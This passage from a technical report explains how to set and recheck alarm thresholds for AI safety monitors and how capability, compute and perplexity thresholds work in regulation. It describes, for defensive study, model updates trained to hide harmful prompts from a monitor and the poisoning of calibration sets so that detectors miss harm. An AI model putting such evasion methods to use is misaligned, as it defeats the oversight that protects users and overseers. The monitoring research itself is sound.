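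Suppose an operator has scores from nine harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest. If a tenth harmless case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks highest, which has a 1 in 10 chance of happening.

With n calibration scores, the new score has n + 1 possible places, and n + 1 − k of them lie above the threshold. The chance of a false alarm is

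(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1),

and the rule for k keeps this at or below α. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) sets out the same argument as a formal proof. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve, and the monitor doesn't have to be any good.

The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten scores is equally likely. Keeping the old threshold after an update breaks this condition, because the nine old scores come from one system and the new score from another. Rescoring the calibration cases on the updated system restores it, but only if those cases still resemble the traffic.

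The guarantee limits the false alarm rate, not the share of harmful cases missed. Angelopoulos and Bates applied the method to a toxic comment classifier with a 10% false alarm target, and it caught 70% of the toxic comments. A monitor that produced random numbers would have the same guarantee and catch about 10%.

The guarantee also doesn't cover each subgroup separately. If a tenth of a site's harmless prompts come from nurses asking about drug doses, a monitor could flag all of those and no other harmless prompts and still meet a 10% false-positive target. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend a separate threshold for each group that needs its own guarantee. Each group then needs its own full calibration set, and the monitor needs a group label for each case.

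### How many harmless cases

The smallest rate that n cases can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), reached by setting the threshold at the highest score. Guaranteeing a 10% rate therefore takes at least 9 cases, and a 1% rate takes at least 99.

These minimums are too small for practical use, because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. With 99 cases and a 1% target, about one threshold in seven has an actual false-positive rate above 2%. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the actual rate varies with a standard deviation of about

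√( α(1 − α) / (n + 2) ).

If a threshold is set on 200 cases to give a 5% false-alarm rate, the actual rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. For 95% of such thresholds, the actual rate falls between 2.4% and 8.4%. Two teams could therefore follow the procedure correctly on the same system and end up with false-alarm workloads that differ by a factor of three.

| Target rate | Fewest cases to set a threshold | Cases without an alarm to show the rate is below target | Range for 95% of thresholds set on 1,000 cases |
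|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 8.2% to 11.9% |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 0.003% to 0.37% |

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, using a 10% error rate as their example. A threshold with a 1% target error rate would need about 10,000 cases for the same relative precision.

The third column is for testing a finished threshold with 95% confidence. If the true alarm rate were 1%, the chance of no alarms in 299 independent cases would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So 299 cases without an alarm are good evidence that the rate is below 1%. But a monitor set to exactly 1% will nearly always fail this test, because it raises about three alarms in 299 cases on average.

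An operator who needs that assurance has to choose a stricter threshold. By the same calculation, the highest score is strict enough with 299 calibration cases, and the fifth-highest is strict enough with 1,000. This is the correction by Tong and colleagues described earlier, and it catches fewer hazards. On the bell curves, aiming for 0.5% instead of 1% reduces the share caught from 37% to 28%.

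An ordinary 1% threshold set on 1,000 cases will usually produce between 3 and 20 alarms when tested on 1,000 others. Twenty alarms may therefore be bad luck, but 60 would mean that the calibration cases don't resemble the test cases or that the software has a fault.

### Cases that resemble each other

All these numbers assume independent cases. Prompts from one user or episodes recorded in one afternoon tend to score alike, so they carry less information than their number suggests. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, shows that with groups of m cases, the variance of the actual rate grows by a factor of about

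1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two cases from the same group falling on the same side of the threshold. In the extreme case, each group of four is one case copied four times. For a 10% threshold set on 200 such cases, the standard deviation in simulation rose from 2.1 to 4.1 percentage points.

How much information is lost depends on where the threshold lies. In one collection of documents, 1,000 rows held as much information as about 217 independent rows for a threshold at the median, but about 621 for a threshold at the 95th percentile. The correlation between the scores themselves is a poor substitute for ρ. Noonan gives an example in which that correlation is zero but the variance is still 44% higher than for independent cases.

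For a robot, each episode counts as one case, however many scores the monitor computes during it. Römer and colleagues set target false-positive rates as low as 1%, but the ranking argument can't guarantee a rate below 2% with their 50 simulated episodes or below 9% with their 10 real ones. Jadhav and colleagues used five real episodes, which can't guarantee a rate below 17%, so they set the alarm for a 50% rate and didn't report the actual one.

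### Why misses are harder to bound

The same arithmetic works for misses, with hazardous cases in place of harmless ones. To show a miss rate below 10%, an operator needs 29 independent hazards, all of them caught. For a miss rate below 1%, the number is again 299.

Finding enough hazards is difficult. At a base rate of 0.1%, it takes about 29,000 cases to find 29 hazards and about 299,000 to find 299. Reviewers also have to check cases the monitor didn't flag, because those contain the hazards it missed. For the bell curves with a 1% false-positive rate, only about 1 in 1,600 unflagged cases would be hazardous.

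Most operators therefore use hazards from past incidents or write and stage their own. These can provide enough cases, but a bound based on them covers only hazards of the same kind. Römer and colleagues calibrate on data that contains no failures, so their guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures.

A modest set of known hazards can reveal a large drop in detection. If a monitor caught 74 of 100 stored attacks before an update and 37 afterwards, the drop would be very unlikely to be due to chance. A fall from 74 to 70 would be much harder to distinguish from chance.

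Counting each type of hazard separately also helps. Shire and Kim tested updates deliberately trained to hide one category of harmful prompt from a monitor. For one of the three categories, three of five attempts lowered detection without triggering either the AUROC rule or the estimate based on harmless scores. A check on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category flagged all three. They designed this check after seeing the attack results, so it has not faced an attacker trying to avoid it.

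### Repairs after a model update

Shire and Kim compared several ways to repair a probe without new labels, using the nine cells of their first phase. In those cells, the updates had multiplied the false-positive rate at the frozen threshold by 1.6 to 17. A value of 1 in the table means the repair met the 1% target exactly.

| Repair | False-positive rate divided by target |
|---|---|
| Reset the threshold on stored harmless prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 |
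| Reset the threshold on fresh harmless prompts | 0.96 to 1.02 |
| Match quantiles on live traffic, 1% harmful before and after | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| Match quantiles on live traffic, harmful share rises from 1% to 5% | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Rescale the hidden states using a balanced set of prompts | 1.01 to 1.71 |
| Rescale the hidden states using live traffic, 1% harmful | 4.7 to 24 |

Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts is the simplest method and worked best. But the stored, fresh and test prompts all came from the same collections, so these results are close to the best an operator could expect. If users have changed since the operator stored the prompts, fresh prompts should work better than stored ones.

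Resetting the threshold did not always preserve detection. After Mistral-7B's update from base to chat model, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 40% before the update. In the other model pairs, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

To match quantiles, the operator finds the old threshold's percentile among the scores of traffic from before the update, then sets the new threshold to the score at the same percentile afterwards. The traffic doesn't need to be labelled, but the method assumes that the share of harmful prompts stays the same. If that share rises, harmful prompts make up more of the top scores and push the threshold up.

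On the bell curves, a rise in the harmful share from 1% to 5% would cut detection from 37% to 22%. In Shire and Kim's tests on the Aegis prompts, the same rise left detection at 21% to 23%. The monitor therefore catches a smaller share of attacks as they become more common.

Rescaling re-estimates the mean and spread of each number in the hidden state from live traffic. The probe's original scale came from equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but live traffic is nearly all harmless, so its average lies further towards the harmless side. Measured against that average, ordinary prompts look more harmful than they are. Rescaling gave worse results than keeping the original scale in eight of the nine cells.

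Duan's map from the new hidden states back to the old ones may be worth trying when an update has damaged the ranking and the operator has no labels. The operator should then set the threshold again on the mapped scores.

Refitting the probe requires labelled cases from the new system. Refitting brought almost no improvement in the updates Shire and Kim studied, where the old probe's ranking still held. Duan found that when ranking had worsened, a retrained probe typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC.

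Recalibration can make a detector miss more harmful cases if some of them get into the reference set. At a strict threshold, a few may be enough, so operators should control who can add to the set.

### Sixteen local labels against borrowed calibration

An operator with few labels might reuse a calibration from another task. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this with AI judges, which are language models that estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Their main comparison used eight judges and eight tasks, including maths, coding and summarising. They fitted an adjustment to each judge's probabilities on one task and applied it to another, for a total of 448 transfers.

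Temperature scaling and Platt scaling are two standard ways to adjust a judge's probabilities. Both convert a probability p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Temperature scaling then divides the log-odds by one fitted number, while Platt scaling multiplies them by one fitted number and adds another. The table shows how often the adjusted probabilities were less accurate than the judge's original ones.

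| Adjustment | Fitted on another task | Fitted on 16 labels from the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |

Platt scaling clearly worked better when fitted on labels from the target task than when borrowed from another task. With temperature scaling, the difference was small enough to be chance, so much of the harm from borrowing came from the choice of scaling method. Borrowing did worse with four stronger judges, where Platt scaling fitted on another task made the probabilities less accurate in 55% of transfers.

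Sixteen labels can correct a general tendency to overconfidence, but they are too few to set a strict threshold, because sixteen harmless cases can't guarantee a false-positive rate below 1 in 17, or about 6%.

Better probabilities can also lead to worse decisions if the cut-off stays the same. In one test, the judge accepted an answer when its probability was at least 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks lowered many probabilities but hardly changed the order of the scores. As a result, the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average decision loss rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

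Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibrated probabilities on a new task from unlabelled data alone. Suppose a judge gives every answer the same score. The unlabelled data then look identical whether 25% or 75% of the answers are correct, so any probability the method reports is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases. Recalibrating without labels therefore always depends on an assumption about what stayed the same.

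### Reweighting old cases

One such assumption is that the mix of inputs has changed but the relationship between inputs and correct outputs has not. Suppose a calibration set is half infants and half adults, while a hospital's patients are 5% infants. The operator can keep the old cases and give the adults more weight when computing the quantile. The guarantee still holds if the weights are right.

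Estimating the weights is difficult when each input is a list of thousands of numbers. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, trained a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and used its odds as weights. For three of the four safety classifiers tested, the second classifier separated the two sets perfectly. Every old input then looked equally unlike the new traffic and received the minimum weight of 0.1, and equal weights leave the threshold almost unchanged.

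This failure produced no error message. The effective sample size, a standard diagnostic, was 300 out of 300, which normally suggests that the weights are reliable.

Leong measured how often a safety classifier's set of plausible labels included the correct one, with a target of 90%. For Llama Guard, this share fell from 89% to 54% when the traffic changed to real jailbreak prompts, and reweighting raised it to only 56%. After Leong compressed each input to 32 numbers, reweighting raised the share to 89%. The same step raised ShieldGemma's share from 69% to 90%. With 128 numbers, the method failed again for both classifiers.

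The test was unusually hard for the method. The calibration cases were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful, so the inputs had changed in meaning as well as in mix. Leong also checked the compression on only one kind of change.

In Leong's design, reweighting is triggered by an alarm that detects changed traffic by comparing the latest scores with a stored sample. This alarm has its own threshold. When harmless traffic included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The shift alarm would therefore also need recalibration on representative traffic.

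### Thresholds that adjust themselves

A threshold can also move a little after each case. For robot failure monitors, Jadhav and colleagues use the update

τ ← τ + η(alarm − α),

where τ is the threshold, η is a step size, and "alarm" is 1 if the monitor raised one and 0 if it did not. They apply it only after successful episodes, because only those can produce a false alarm. With a 10% target and a step of 0.05, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each quiet success lowers it by 0.005. The two balance when one success in ten triggers an alarm.

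The rule has a long-run bound that holds even if conditions keep changing. After N successes with A false alarms, the threshold has moved by η(A − αN) in total. It can't go far outside the range of the scores, which run from 0 to 1. Above 1 there are no alarms, so it falls, and below 0 every success triggers one, so it rises. The total movement is therefore at most 1 + η, and dividing by ηN gives

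|A/N − α| ≤ (1 + η) / (ηN).

With a step of 0.05, the overall false-positive rate is guaranteed to be within 21/N of the target, where N is the number of successes. That is about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes, but 21 points after 100, which is too loose to be much use to the operator. The guarantee also does not cover the detection rate.

In simulation, the false-positive rate was 8.2% to 8.9% across the sets of tasks, close to the 10% target. It rose to 19% to 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. Under those conditions the robot failed in 45% to 78% of episodes, so a block of 60 episodes contained only about 13 to 33 successes from which to adjust the threshold. The long-run bound still held because it averages over all conditions.

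On the tasks used to design it, the monitor caught 29% of failures when its threshold was updated after every episode, compared with 94% when it was updated only after successes. Updating after every episode means that correct alarms raise the threshold as well as false ones, which drives the share of all episodes with an alarm towards 10% even when far more of them fail.

The method depends on knowing how each episode would have ended. Jadhav and colleagues point out that if an alarm stops the robot, the operator can't observe that outcome. The operator then has to let some flagged episodes continue or ask a person to judge them. A prompt filter has the same problem, since someone must decide which blocked prompts were harmless.

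### Keep, reset, refit or withdraw

To decide what to do, an operator can run stored or newly recorded cases through the changed system, ideally before it goes live. The examples in the table come from earlier sections.

| Result on the changed system | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate and detection are both within tolerance | Keep the threshold | Mistral-7B on a newer chip |
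| The false-positive rate is off, but detection is good enough at a new threshold | Reset the threshold | Mistral-7B, base to chat model |
| Detection is too low even at a new threshold, but retraining restores it | Refit the monitor, then set a new threshold | Probes for closely matched harmful and legitimate requests |
| Detection stays too low after refitting, or nobody can measure it | Withdraw the monitor | Failure monitor for π0 on a real arm |

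The tolerance has to allow for chance variation. With a 1% target and 1,000 harmless cases each for calibration and testing, a test rate between 0.5% and 2% is weak evidence of a change. An operator who can't accept that much uncertainty needs more cases.

Detection is best judged after resetting the threshold. The Mistral chat update halved detection but preserved the ranking, so a reset would probably have recovered most of the loss without retraining.

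Refitting a monitor changes its scores, so the old threshold no longer applies. The operator has to repeat all five steps with cases that were not used in the refitting.

Withdrawing a monitor leaves a gap in protection. Until a working monitor is available, the operator can keep the old version of the system running, send cases to human reviewers, or restrict what the new version may do. A robot, for example, can run more slowly or behind a fence.

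## Thresholds in evaluations of dangerous capabilities

Monitors apply thresholds to single prompts, images or episodes, but companies and governments also set thresholds for whole models. A developer has to add safeguards or take on legal duties if its model scores above a threshold on a test of hacking or biology skills, or if training the model took more than a certain amount of computation. A developer may decide only a few times a year whether a model has crossed a threshold, and each decision covers all later uses of the model.

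### What a capability score measures

Suppose a company will add safeguards once a model solves half the tasks in a hacking test. The model's score depends on its weights, the tools it can use, the instructions it receives, the number of attempts it gets and how much the tester spends on each attempt.

The number of attempts alone can decide the result. If a model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts at each task, its chance of at least one success in ten is

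1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

The same model would therefore score well below the company's threshold with one attempt per task and above it with ten. If a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a task, it has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 63% chance in a hundred.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a model always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, its score stays at 10% however many attempts it gets. Testers can find out whether repeated attempts help by running each task several times and counting how many tasks the model solves at least once.

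Extra attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker can see at once whether a program has opened the server and can quickly discard nine failures. Someone with ten procedures for growing a virus would have to test them in a laboratory to find the one that works. The number of attempts allowed in a test should therefore reflect how easily an attacker could check the results.

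An evaluation with too few attempts can also miss a real ability. As with the alarms in the previous section, 29 failures in a row show only that the success rate is below 10%, with 95% confidence. At a rate just below 10%, someone with ten tries would still have a nearly 65% chance of at least one success.

The token limit also affects results, though not equally for every model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) tested two unnamed models on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with limits of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens per attempt. The researchers recorded whether each attempt succeeded and how many tokens it used, then simulated lower limits. For example, an attempt that succeeded after 200,000 tokens would count as a failure under a limit of 150,000.

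Success rates rose much more slowly beyond about 150,000 tokens. A much larger budget made almost no difference for model E, although it usually used every token before failing. When model F failed, it had usually stopped long before the limit, so a larger budget could not have prevented most of its failures. The models used similar numbers of tokens when they succeeded.

It would be risky to assume from this that a budget of a few hundred thousand tokens is enough on other tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found substantial overall gains from larger budgets, but the gains varied sharply between benchmarks. Benchmarks also differed in whether feedback on earlier answers helped, and in whether a fixed budget worked better as one long attempt or several parallel ones. According to the study, a small gain under its own procedure does not rule out a larger one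 with other tools.

Some test settings need more attention than others. In the Cybench study's wider analysis, most of the factors examined had little effect on success rates, and the choice of benchmark had the largest effect. But a developer can't know in advance which settings matter for a new model. If the test gives the model fewer tools or a smaller budget than its users will have, a dangerous model can pass.

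### Training compute as a legal threshold

Lawmakers have mostly avoided these problems by using the amount of computation that went into training. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations. Its developer knows the parameter and token counts before training starts, so it can work out which rules will apply without testing the model. An auditor can check the operation count against the number of chips and the hours they ran.

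The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission and, under Article 55, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can also designate models below this threshold. The Commission expects these duties to apply to only a few companies.

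California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and includes later fine-tuning in the total. A developer that crosses it must publish a report on the model before releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

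Both thresholds let more capable models through each year because developers can get more capability from the same amount of training compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that reaching the same capability takes about six times less compute each year. At that pace, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. The compute required would fall below California's threshold almost at once and below the EU's after about 15 months.

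IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer. The models below 10²⁶ included some that pushed the frontier of capabilities. McCandlish adds that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation.

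backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, and worries that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters would miss dangerous projects. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If they did, the California threshold still covers the company's strongest models but misses others that are nearly as strong.

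Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The change would cover more of the capable models, but also more models that pose little danger. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI reports, its benefit would last only about 15 months.

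Computation after training weakens the link further. Reasoning models can work on a problem at length before answering, and an agent can try a task many times. None of this computation counts towards either threshold, so a developer can improve a model's results by letting it run longer, without more training. McCandlish argues that regulators should also consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research.

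### Perplexity as a common yardstick

OpenAI has proposed a measure that accounts for better training methods. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. On 30 November, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, built a wider plan on this idea in *People must remain in control of the future*.

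Perplexity measures how badly the next piece of text surprises a model. The tester takes text that was not in the training data and records the probability q that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average surprise over T tokens, in bits:

loss = −(1/T) × (log₂ q₁ + log₂ q₂ + … + log₂ q_T),

and perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/16, its loss is 4 bits and its perplexity is 16, the same as if it were guessing among 16 equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

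Models divide text into tokens differently, so comparing their perplexity per token can be misleading. Suppose two models both have a loss of 1 bit per byte of text, so they predict it equally well. If the first model's tokens average 4 bytes, it has a loss of 4 bits per token and a perplexity of 2⁴ = 16. If the second model's tokens average 5 bytes, its perplexity is 2⁵ = 32. A perplexity limit of 20 would pass the first model and stop the second. Developers can avoid this problem by reporting loss in bits per byte.

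Under OpenAI's plan, AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before exceeding each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit is meant to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI did not propose a number for it, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

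### The case for a common measure

Unlike a capability test, perplexity does not depend on tools, prompts or the number of attempts, and it changes gradually, so a developer can see a limit approaching. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) acknowledges that perplexity has also stayed useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Even *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's objections, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the first stage of training.

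Perplexity also reflects progress that a count of operations does not. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes this point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently. A better training method lowers perplexity even when the number of operations stays the same.

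OpenAI, for example, published the results of 13 models, measured on held-out code from its own software. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity. They found that the logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The held-out sample is small, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

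### What perplexity leaves out

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with three objections and published Anthropic's own loss curve. The first objection is that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts to solve problems and write code. The table combines figures from 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica. Higher scores mean greater overall capability.

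| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 is more capable. Mowshowitz finds the same problem over a longer period. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2 has almost the same perplexity as GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier. A limit set slightly below the perplexity of both models would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.2.

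Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and the log-perplexity of its base model. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models. The uncertainty range for that percentage is 35% to 75%.

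If the same holds at the leading companies, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov considers that far from certain, and 19 models are a small sample. A cap would also give developers a reason to put more effort into the second stage, so progress could slow by less than past results suggest. Still, halving the pace may be worthwhile, and the objection mainly shows that a perplexity limit can't work alone.

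Kaplan's second objection is that developers could worsen a model's perplexity without weakening the model, for instance by changing how they train it. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, because the negative logarithm of a zero probability is infinite, yet the model could be extremely capable in every other way.

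Perplexity can also mislead when nobody is trying to cheat. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate of two models, because it also depends on how confident they are. Suppose a model answers two-choice questions with 80% accuracy and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 80%. Its perplexity is 1.65. A new version that is right 90% of the time but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 99.5% has a perplexity of 1.71. The new version makes half as many mistakes but scores worse because it is so confident when it is wrong.

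The third objection is that a limit that applied only to pretraining would probably lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but the scores in the table support the first objection regardless of that interest.

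Even a perfect measure of prediction would not settle where to put the limit, which is the hardest question. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A company could know that its next model's loss will be 5% lower without knowing whether the model will be able to break into a power station's network. Besides loss, Kaplan would therefore track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

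A shared limit would also need shared test text. Other companies can't run their models on OpenAI's private code, and if OpenAI published the code, later models might train on it. Ivanov avoided this problem by using text written after all the models' training cutoffs. The results were similar for web pages, code and a mix of other sources, so the choice of text may matter less than critics fear. Mowshowitz suggests that, for now, each company's models be compared only with its own earlier ones.

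### When an old evaluation covers a new version

Full evaluations are slow and expensive, and developers often release new model versions. They therefore have to decide whether the results for an old version still hold for a new one.

Google leaves a margin between its alert thresholds and its critical capability levels, so in effect the last full assessment covers later versions until the next assessment. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a test score of 60%, the alert threshold is 40%, and scores rise by 10 points every six months. The margin then lasts a year, or six months if scores start to rise twice as fast.

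Google has to notice such a change in time to adjust the threshold. OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times as fast within a few months. Loss does not measure dangerous skills, so Google's margin would not necessarily shrink by that much, but a margin based on the pace of 2025 could have been far too small for 2026.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, compares a new model with an older one. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if three conditions hold. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause serious harm. Its scores on relevant quick benchmarks must be no higher than the older model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. And there must be no known difference, for example in architecture, tools or safeguards, that is likely to raise the risk.

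The older model must already have been shown to comply with the Code, as the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. A developer whose new model passes the comparison can skip the evaluation by independent outsiders that the Code otherwise requires. The developer also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

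The benchmark condition is hard to check with a small number of tasks. Suppose the old and new models each solve about half of 100 tasks. Chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to 14 percentage points between their scores, so equal scores can't rule out a real improvement of 10 points. Reducing this uncertainty to 3 points would take about 2,100 independent tasks for each model. Fewer are enough if both models attempt the same tasks, because tasks that are easy for one are usually easy for the other.

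Some benchmarks would not show an improvement. If the old model already solves 98% of the tasks, a much stronger one can gain only 2 percentage points. Tests that leave room for higher scores are more informative, even if neither model does well on them.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose ten versions in a row each score 2 points higher than the one before. If the developer compares each version only with its predecessor, every change looks negligible, although the total gain is 20 points. Comparing each version with the last model that had a full evaluation would reveal the total gain.

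Both models need the same tools, number of attempts and token budget in these tests, and those settings should match the new product. If a developer keeps the same weights but lets the model run code or work for hours instead of minutes, results from the earlier, weaker setup no longer apply. The Code's third condition covers such changes, but a compute threshold would not.

Equal benchmark scores are also weak evidence that a model's safeguards still work. The Mistral chat update that halved a monitor's detection rate changed how prompts scored on an activation probe, and a test of hacking or biology skills would not measure that change. A developer that relies on such a monitor to keep the risk acceptable has to retest it on the new version, whatever the capability results.

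## What contracts, standards and laws can specify

A rule about a monitor can specify the raw score that triggers an alarm, the harm allowed to reach a person, the error rates on a named population, or the procedure for setting and rechecking the threshold. Many documents combine several of these.

| The rule fixes | Example | What an auditor can check | After a change of system | How a company could game it |
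|---|---|---|---|---|
| A raw score | Block prompts that score above 0.8 | The configuration file | The number stays, but its error rates may not | Change the model so that scores fall |
| An outcome limit | At most 140 newtons on a clamped chest | The force, with a measuring device on site | The limit still applies, and someone has to measure the force again | Measure at points where the robot presses gently |
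| Error rates on a named population | At most 1% false positives on this site's prompts | Alarms in a sample the vendor has not seen | The target still applies, and someone has to test again | Fill the sample with easy cases |
| A procedure | Retest after every update | Dates, records and test results | The procedure applies to the new system too | Choose lax targets, or repeat a test until it passes |

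Limits on outcomes work best when an inspector can measure the harm before anyone gets hurt. An inspector can test a spring and a force sensor in place of a worker's chest, but has no comparable way to measure the harm from a cyberattack or a missed cancer. Rules for monitors that detect cyberattacks or cancers therefore have to rely on error rates or procedures.

### A score from a model that keeps changing

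OpenAI offers developers a moderation model that scores text and images from 0 to 1 in categories such as violence and self-harm. OpenAI says in its documentation that it plans to upgrade the model continuously, so policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time". A forum might block posts that score above 0.8 for violence. After an upgrade, a post that used to score 0.85 might score 0.75 and appear on the site, although the forum's rule has not changed.

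The documentation's examples request the model as "omni-moderation-latest". A customer who uses that name can get a new model without changing any code, and may not notice.

A purely numerical rule also leaves out cases that have no meaningful score. OpenAI's moderation model checks some categories, including hate and harassment, only in text. An image sent without text scores 0 in those categories, so no threshold would catch a photograph of a hateful banner. If the check fails, the customer may receive an error instead of a score, and a program that treats a missing score as a low one will let the content through. When an application displays an answer while a language model is still writing it, the scores arrive only after the answer is complete, so the user may already have read it. OpenAI advises customers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions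 to block.

A customer can ask for version pinning, a contract term under which the vendor keeps a named version available and unchanged until an agreed date. The threshold then stays matched to the model it was set for. Pinning doesn't help if the customer's users change, and it delays improvements such as better detection of new attacks. Since vendors eventually retire old versions, the contract should require a period when the old and new versions are both available, so that the customer can score the same cases on each.

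Alternatively, the vendor can convert each release's scores to a scale on which each value corresponds to a fixed false-positive rate, as Berlin did for fraud detection. The customer can then keep the same threshold, but the rates are accurate only if the customer's harmless cases resemble the vendor's.

### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised medical device usually has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. A predetermined change control plan lets it get permission for specific changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how this works for devices that use AI. The current version is from August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers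 when a change still needs a new application.

The 2024 text describes the following process.

1. The manufacturer lists a small number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data or supporting more X-ray machines. It says whether each change will reach every device or only certain sites, how often it will happen, and whether software will install it automatically.
2. For each change, the manufacturer writes down the test data, the statistical tests and the results that the new version must achieve. It also assesses the risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.
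3. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device, before anyone has seen the results of a change.
4. After making a change, the manufacturer tests the new version on data that its developers could not use. It compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version.
5. If the new version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release the change.
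6. If the new version passes, the manufacturer updates the label, tells users what has changed and monitors how the device performs. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

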